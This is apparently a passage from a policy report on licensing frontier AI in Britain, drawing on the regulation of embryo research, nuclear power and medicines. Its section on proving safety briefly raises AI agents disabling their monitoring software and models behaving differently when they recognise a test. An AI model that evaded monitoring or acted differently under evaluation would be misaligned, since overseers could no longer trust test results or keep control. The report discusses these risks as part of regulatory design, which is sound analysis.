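OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. Under *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These are sensible points for review, and the first covers internal deployment, which most laws barely address. OpenAI can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, whereas a nuclear operator has to persuade ONR.

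None of these evaluators can stop a model. They find problems and publish what they are allowed to, and the company then decides what to do. Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority of the 1980s had no legal power either, but it went further by formally approving or rejecting particular projects.

### Should the testers become the regulator?

Britain's main contribution to this system is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 that tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies give it early access, and its tests can produce important findings. For example, it recently reported that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

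The obvious proposal is to turn AISI into the licensing body, since it already has the experts. The main objection is that companies cooperate with AISI partly because it cannot punish them. A developer who shows AISI an unfinished model gets useful advice, but would be more guarded if the same staff could later refuse it a licence. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate, with calls for regulation growing. A licensing body also has to follow fair procedures, hear appeals and defend its decisions in court, which the researchers AISI needs to keep might not want to do.

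One answer is to leave AISI as it is and create a separate regulator that uses its results. The HFEA divides the work similarly on a smaller scale, with inspectors gathering the evidence and a committee deciding. A separate regulator would not fully solve the problem, because companies would still know that anything AISI found could count against them. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models even if the regulator were separate, according to a *Guardian* report cited in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

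The fear is reasonable, but it shows how weak the present arrangement is. If AISI would lose its access as soon as the government displeased the companies, the companies already have a say in how Britain regulates them.

### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, reported on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI disagrees with them about safety. The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements:

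- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' claims about safety
- too little control over training, containment and internal deployment
- no duty to provide evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as open-weight models
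- inadequate liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee made recommendations on every one. A body that could get access, demand evidence, control internal use and halt deployment would have most of the HFEA's powers. It would become a licensing body if the law also made companies wait for its approval.

The first gap may be the hardest to fill. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee thinks the government, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept. This is closer to animal research, where the Home Secretary is formally responsible, than to the HFEA, where ministers have no say in individual projects. It would give the decisions a clear democratic basis,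 but the ministers who want AI investment would also be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

The committee thought no single law would be enough. It suggested combining targeted regulation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wanted the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

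### Reynolds says no

In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Byrne in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far the rules should go.

The warnings then became more urgent. On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs his four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent experts to check on developers, possibly from inside their laboratories, and AI as a force for good. On 5 December the head of MI6,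 Blaise Metreweli, said independent testing before commercial release should become the norm, including for open-weight models. She compared AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, 25,000 times as much.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty the following day. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and he feared that if Britain legislated alone, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that he thought Britain needed those models to deal with the same risks that worried people. According to Constantin, Byrne answers that Parliament can still set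 the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The two men are partly talking about different laws. Reynolds is right that Britain could not license a training run in California. But Britain can decide what companies may sell to British customers, as it does with foreign medicines and cars, so it could require companies to test models before sale. There is some evidence on whether companies would then stay away. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI as an argument against regulation. It compared releases in Europe with those in the United States, and found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

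Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7 per cent. The EU had the AI Act and strict privacy and competition rules, which together were associated with only four more delayed or missing releases in every hundred. This suggests that Reynolds exaggerates the danger from a modest testing duty. It is weaker evidence about a true licence, because a body that could refuse permission would probably cause longer delays than one that collects reports. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU and easier to leave. Even one missing model could matter a great deal if British hospitals and banks needed it to find security flaws in their software before attackers did.

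Reynolds's objection that the threat of compulsory testing might drive developers away could also apply to his own government's cyber bill amendment, which on Smith's reading would let ministers test foreign companies' models and penalise them for refusing. The difference may be that the government could choose when to use those powers, whereas a general duty would apply to every frontier model.

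For now, ministers prefer an international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and ministers want to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham hopes countries will agree on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter, but he has kept open the option of acting in Britain before the talks finish.

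## Which design features carry over to frontier AI?

Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy and now at the University of Cambridge, has made a prominent case for learning from Britain's embryo law. *AI Needs You* (Harding, 2024) uses the histories of the space race, IVF and the internet to argue that democracies can steer a powerful technology. She wants AI development to have peaceful aims, stay within limits, serve a purpose rather than profit, and rest on public trust.

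Verity Harding dislikes the usual comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. In an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she argues that talk of an AI arms race helps to bring one about, and that in an arms race "anything goes in pursuit of winning". She prefers the example of IVF. According to the interview, Britain's IVF rules became a gold standard by taking the technology out of politics.

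The history of embryo research only partly supports Harding. MPs voted for a ban seven months after Warnock reported, and did not back licensed research until five years later, after a long campaign and a trial of licensing. Harding's four aims are also too general for licensing, since an inspector could not use them to decide whether a training run should go ahead.

Reviewers of the book have other doubts. Ruth Aylett, in the Morning Star, agrees that Warnock stopped IVF from becoming a "political punchbag" in Britain, but complains that Harding's "we" means official society and leaves out the labour movement. The omission matters more for AI than it did for embryos, because unions represent people whose jobs are at stake. Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, finds the book readable but perhaps too hopeful. Mike Williams, in his *Book Review* for Exeter Cathedral, questions whether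 one country's example suits a global industry and worries about how long Britain took.

In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, Smakman and Davies (2024) look instead to the regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They conclude that AI needs independent regulators with legal powers and enough money, monitoring of products after release, and a way for people to get redress, perhaps through an ombudsman. Britain built its older regimes bit by bit as harms grew, but Smakman and Davies think the government could set up an AI regulator in advance and adjust it later. Their examples resemble AI more closely than embryo research does, because they involve rich companies with millions of customers. But hardly anyone thinks selling medicines is wrong in itself, so medicines regulation is a poor guide to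 handling moral objections.

Other writers compare AI to nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and sorts it into four groups: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Harding's complaint about arms races applies to the work on security, but it is not an argument against copying how reactor inspectors work.

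### What the older regulators could take for granted

The Department of Health and Social Care's 2023 review called the HFEA "small and focused". The HFEA regulates one narrow field, and Parliament has listed the purposes that justify the research. A frontier model can serve many purposes, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, and its full potential is unclear even to its developers. A frontier AI regulator therefore has no single benefit to weigh against the risk.

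AI companies are also far richer than anyone the HFEA deals with. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending the equivalent of the HFEA's annual income on computing about every two hours, and the equivalent of AISI's annual budget every day. The HFEA can ask a university scientist to review a rival's project, but a licensing body for frontier AI would find it harder to recruit independent reviewers. Many of the people who best understand how to train a frontier model work for the likely applicants, and these companies can easily outbid a government for the rest.

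Most frontier AI companies are in the United States or China. There are so few that a regulator could easily find them, but other countries have little power over them. Their size also makes the heaviest sanction, closure, less believable. Closing a fertility clinic hurts its patients, but shutting down an AI company that hospitals and banks rely on could hurt most of the country.

Embryologists took 32 years to get from growing embryos in the laboratory for seven days to growing them for thirteen, but new AI models can make a test obsolete in months. Mistakes with AI are also harder to undo, because nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of a model.

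Finally, IVF gave people a reason to want embryo research. Infertile couples and families with inherited diseases lobbied for it, and MPs could picture the babies. Chatbots are popular too, but someone who is happy with today's chatbot has no obvious need for a more powerful one. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but even a sum that large is unlikely to move anyone as a sick child does. A cure discovered with AI might one day give people a reason to want frontier AI research.

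The public wants a regulator more than it wants the research. Halpern cites two 2023 Ipsos polls of Americans. In one, more than 70 per cent wanted standards to test the safety of AI, and in the other, 83 per cent did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. Smakman and Davies report that an independent regulator was the most popular choice in a national British survey.

### Ten features

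| Feature | Does it carry over? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Broad inquiry before legislation | Partly | Make the inquiry permanent, and create a regulator without waiting for it |
| Absolute limits in statute | A few | Forbid actions instead of levels of ability |
| Case-by-case licences with a necessity test | Partly | Apply the test to risky steps, not to the whole model |
| Lay members | Yes | Let experts estimate the risk and lay members judge whether to accept it |
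| No duty to promote the industry | Yes | Keep the regulator out of the business department |
| Proof of safety by the applicant | Partly | Accept narrower claims, and make licences short |
| Resident inspectors | Yes, where the developers are | Give inspectors the company's computer records |
| Published decisions | Yes | Let the regulator decide what to withhold |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | Add large fines, and punish only deliberate acts |
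| Changes of limit reserved to the legislature | Not as it stands | Let the regulator tighten a limit quickly, but not loosen it |

### An inquiry that does not end

Britain took just over eight years to pass an Act after appointing Warnock. That was fast enough because no laboratory came near the fourteen-day limit in that time. On the same timetable, an AI inquiry appointed in July 2018 would have led to a law in November 2026, and ChatGPT came out halfway through that period.

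In *How we can engineer an independent genetics body*, Warnock (1999) later argued for a model that suits AI better, a standing royal commission on genetic engineering that would be independent, could meet in public, and would let anyone give evidence. A permanent commission on AI could report every year on questions that safety tests cannot settle, such as whether children should have AI companions. Public deliberation can be quick. The Nuffield Council's citizens' summit on embryo research met six times in two months. Meanwhile, Parliament could create a regulator with the least disputed powers, such as accessing models and requiring incident reports.

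The commission would need a manageable remit. Warnock's committee had to leave out abortion, and Warnock thought it pointless to recommend a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce. An AI commission that left out jobs would finish sooner, but it would exclude the people Aylett thinks Harding forgot. It would probably do better to include jobs and leave out copyright, which is already before the courts.

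### Limits on what people do

Warnock defended the fourteen-day limit by saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). In 2017 she wrote that regulation had to have legal status and that law needs certainty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*.

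Nobody has found an equivalent number for AI, but an Act can still set definite rules for what people may do. It could forbid letting AI systems improve themselves without human approval, or publishing the weights of a model that the regulator has not tested. Whether the regulator has tested a model is a yes-or-no question, even if experts disagree about what the tests showed.

These limits would give the public less assurance than the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, which sets a point where the research must stop. A rule that every model must be tested before publication would ensure only that someone had examined each model.

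### Necessary for what?

An embryo researcher has to state an aim, so reviewers can ask whether mice or stem cells would do instead. The developer of a general-purpose model can always name some purpose that requires a better model, so if the regulator asked whether the whole model was necessary, the answer would nearly always be yes. The HFEA faces a milder version of this problem with basic research.

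The necessity test would be more useful for particular decisions, where a proposal can be compared with a safer substitute, as an animal experiment can be compared with a test on cells in a dish. A company might want to give its AI research agents live internet access when a stored copy of the relevant pages would do. It might want to publish a model's weights when paid access that the company could shut off would serve most users just as well.

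The number of cases would be manageable. If a dozen developers each applied for four large training runs and four internal deployments a year, the regulator would make 96 decisions annually. Eight Home Office inspectors granted nearly five times as many animal project licences in 2024. AI applications would take much longer to assess, but the regulator could assign a separate team to each application.

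### Lay members

Some fertility doctors think the HFEA has too many lay members. In Progress Educational Trust's *Authority over assisted reproduction*, Dr Taranissi argues that a regulator of emerging techniques needs more expertise, and that the HFEA should reconsider its lay majority, especially if members gain the power to impose sanctions. AI companies could make the same complaint with more reason, because few lay people could check a claim about how a model works.

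AI experts are more likely than fertility experts to have a stake in a licensing decision. At the HFEA's board meeting in November 2025, three members declared consultancy or advisory work in the fertility sector, and a board of fourteen can manage that many conflicts. An AI expert might have to declare shares worth millions in the company applying for the licence. Lay members would therefore be useful for their independence as well as their moral judgement.

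Experts could estimate the risk and explain how uncertain they are, and a panel with a lay majority could decide whether to accept the risk. Some of the lay members should come from trade unions and from occupations that AI is changing. Otherwise the panel would consist of the same official society that Aylett complains about.

### No duty to promote AI

Smakman and Davies warn against giving an AI regulator a second objective, such as innovation or economic growth, because they found that in other sectors this could compromise safety without much benefit to the public. Gilbert + Tobin's *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a law firm's summary of their work, gives the example of the British medicines regulator, which has had to encourage innovation since 2021. Some observers believe it now pays more attention to the industry's needs than to patients' safety, particularly when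 it speeds up approvals. That is an opinion rather than a measured harm, but Parliament could easily avoid the problem by not giving a new AI regulator a second objective.

A licensing body under the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would start with much the same conflict that Congress tried to end by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. It could instead answer to another department or directly to Parliament. It should still consider what the public would lose if it refused a licence, such as earlier access to a medical advance, because an overcautious regulator can also cause deaths. It can do that without a duty to help the industry grow.

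### Proving that a model is safe

A nuclear operator can base its safety case partly on the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI company can also measure failures, often more cheaply. For example, it may want to show that its internal AI agents will not disable their monitoring software. If each task has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*.

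Three million trials without a failure would therefore show that the agents fail less than once in a million tasks. A software company could run that many. But if the agents carried out a million tasks a day, they could still fail almost once a day.

The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the trials are like real work. Unlike a valve, some AI models behave differently when they can recognise a test, and more trials of the same kind would not correct the resulting error.

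For now, companies could more easily prove narrower claims, such as that an agent has no route to the internet or that staff can stop it within a minute. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for controls on what a company does than for predictions about everything a model might do. A licence based on such controls should be short-term and lapse if the company connects the model to new tools. The regulator or another independent body should design the tests, as Smakman and Davies recommend, so that companies cannot choose easy ones.

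### Inspectors on the premises

Resident inspectors should work better for frontier AI than for most industries because there are few frontier developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the Pentagon keeps staff inside contractors' factories during weapons production, rather than waiting for a weapon to fail.

Placing ten inspectors at each of a dozen companies would take 120 people and, at £200,000 each, cost £24 million a year, less than a third of AISI's budget. The hard part would be finding 120 people who were good enough and would turn down a better-paid job at the company they were inspecting. The law could bar them from taking such a job for a year or two after they stop inspecting, though this would make recruitment even harder.

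Inspectors would need direct access to an AI company's training records, logs of internal use and safety reports, because walking around its offices would show them little more than people at computers, whereas at a nuclear plant they might notice a leaking pipe. British inspectors could insist on this access at Google DeepMind in London, but in California they would need either an American law or the company's consent.

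### Publication and punishment

The HFEA can put recordings of its board meetings online because little that its members discuss would help a criminal. An AI regulator could not broadcast a discussion of how a model helped someone design a virus, but it could publish who had applied, what it had decided and why, leaving out the dangerous details. Companies would be less able to hide embarrassing findings if the regulator chose what to leave out and a tribunal could review those choices. The regulator should also publish refusals and withdrawn applications, so that outsiders could judge how strict it was.

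The threat of prison suits embryo research because the crime is clearly defined and the scientist lives in Britain. It might also work on AI executives who live within the court's jurisdiction. Small fines would not work, since California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 13 minutes.

Criminal offences should cover deliberate acts, such as training a model without a licence or lying to an inspector. Building a model that turns out to be more capable than anyone forecast should not be a crime, because staff would then have a reason not to investigate its capabilities. For less serious failings, the regulator would need the power to impose fines in proportion to turnover and to stop one project without closing the company. The HFEA can suspend the licence for a single research project, but it cannot fine anyone.

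### Who may move the limit

MPs in 1990 could accept embryo research more easily because only Parliament could extend the 14-day limit. That reassurance depended on the limit staying the same if Parliament did nothing. An AI threshold based on training compute gets weaker every year, because better methods let developers train more capable models without crossing it. Developers therefore benefit if legislators delay updating it.

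Parliament is unlikely to keep up with advances in frontier AI. PoliticsHome notes that Parliament has updated the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act only once, even though laboratories can now grow embryos beyond its fourteen-day limit. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) suggested that the Act should set out principles and let the regulator specify which techniques it can license. An AI law would need some of this flexibility, although it gives more power to unelected regulators.

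Parliament could keep control by treating stricter and looser rules differently. The regulator could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse unless both Houses approved it within, say, forty days. Ministers made many of the Covid restrictions in a similar way. Only Parliament could raise a threshold or remove a ban, which would give opponents of AI development the assurance that MPs had in 1990. Companies would know that no new restriction could last more than a few weeks without a vote in Parliament.

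### Would developers leave?

Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that proposing rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules, Constantin reports. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer (not the author of *AI Needs You*), told the Lords that she understood the fear that technologists would "simply go elsewhere", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

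A licensing law might lead developers to move, or to stay abroad and refuse to sell to Britain. Moving is mainly a worry for the United States, where most leading Western developers are. A company cannot quickly move its staff and data centres, though it could build its next data centre in another country. A licensing law would therefore work better if America's allies had similar rules.

The greater danger for Britain is that companies will withhold their models. Halpern recalls that Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the draft AI Act and then stayed. But Britain is a smaller market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) supports a flexible British regulator for the most advanced AI, but acknowledges that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry.

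Britain would be unwise to impose its own long approval process on every foreign model. It could instead accept the findings of a trusted foreign regulator, as it does for some medicines, and refuse only models that seemed especially dangerous. No such regulator exists for AI yet, so Britain would have to start with AISI's tests. Reynolds's objection is therefore strong against a demanding licence in Britain alone, but much weaker against one in the United States.

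American opponents would reply that China will not wait. Harding thinks such talk creates the race it describes, and she may be right about the politics. But the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American ones. If an American regulator took a year over every application, the US could lose that lead. To avoid this, the regulator would have to decide ordinary cases in weeks and save long reviews for models that were a large advance.

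### Would the regulator always be late?

The HFEA's history gives some reason for pessimism. A former HFEA director of communications, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, says the organisation was "a shambles" in 2002–03. Its budget was still capped at the original level, although it had many more clinics and laboratories to oversee. AI is growing much faster than IVF did, so an AI regulator with a capped budget could fall behind sooner.

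When the regulator is slow, a licence has an advantage over ordinary rules because companies must wait for permission, rather than releasing models freely and leaving the public to bear the risk until officials catch up. The wait gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but also a reason to lobby for automatic approval after a deadline. Parliament should refuse automatic approval, because it would let a company get a model approved by submitting more evidence than the regulator had time to read.

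Parliament could also make the regulator's budget grow with the industry. A 0.1 per cent levy on computing spending would raise nearly $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than four times the HFEA's total income. Companies should pay whether or not they get their licences, so that the regulator gains no income by granting them.

Even a rich regulator would sometimes discover a danger only after a product's release, because it cannot test for one that nobody has thought of. For this reason, Smakman and Davies want regulators to keep monitoring products after release, though they found that some sectors lack the resources to do it well. If monitoring reveals a danger in a model that runs on a company's own computers, the model can be recalled. An open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so the regulator should demand stronger evidence of safety before a company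 publishes one.

### Whom would it protect?

AI companies have already spent heavily to influence regulation. According to Halpern, technology companies' lobbyists spent more than €100 million in a single year trying to make the EU's rules voluntary. An AI regulator would also depend on the companies for information, much as Japan's nuclear regulator depended on TEPCO.

Smakman and Davies recommend having several independent institutions that can check one another. For AI, these could include AISI, university researchers, and outside evaluators whom the companies could not dismiss. A regulator that licensed a model AISI considered dangerous would have to explain its decision publicly. This would make regulatory capture harder, provided the institutions did not all recruit from the same few companies.

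Halpern is most interested in a proposal from the law professor Chinmayi Sharma to license AI engineers as professionals, with required qualifications, codes of conduct and liability for malpractice. An engineer who risked losing a licence would have a stronger reason to refuse a reckless order. But a company could still give the order to a more compliant colleague, and a licence for engineers would not give anyone the power to stop a model. It would usefully supplement a licence for the developer but could not replace it.

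Regulation could also protect big companies from competition, even if the regulator is honest. A $10 million application would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million project. A licence that applied only to the largest developers would avoid most of this unfairness, since that part of the market is already expensive to enter.

Open-weight developers would be the main exception. If the regulator often refused to let them publish, the companies that sell access to closed models would have fewer rivals. That loss of competition may be justified for models that could help someone build a weapon. It would be much harder to justify for ordinary models, so the regulator should have to name a particular danger each time it refuses.

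### Permission for work that should stop

Some people think frontier AI should not be developed at all. Constantin reports that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause. Someone with that view could see a licence as a government certificate that makes dangerous work look respectable.

The history of embryo research gives this objection some support. A voluntary licensing body supplied MPs with material and gave supporters a working example of regulated research. But even the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, which wanted the research banned, acknowledges that the licence requirement prevents researchers from destroying embryos except for approved purposes. Opponents got some restrictions, though far fewer than they wanted.

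People who think AI is currently too dangerous could gain more from licensing than opponents of embryo research did. A pause would need officials who knew where the large training runs were and had the power to stop them, and a licensing body would have such officials. It could also enforce a pause without a new law if the Act allowed it to refuse every application of a certain kind until the evidence improved.

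Parliament would have to write that power into the Act. The embryo Act lists purposes for which research may go ahead, so a licence committee that refused every project on principle would be defying Parliament. If an AI Act likewise assumed that development would continue, supporters of a pause would have good reason to oppose it. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to build such machines would probably oppose it anyway, since even a very strict regulator might one day approve one.
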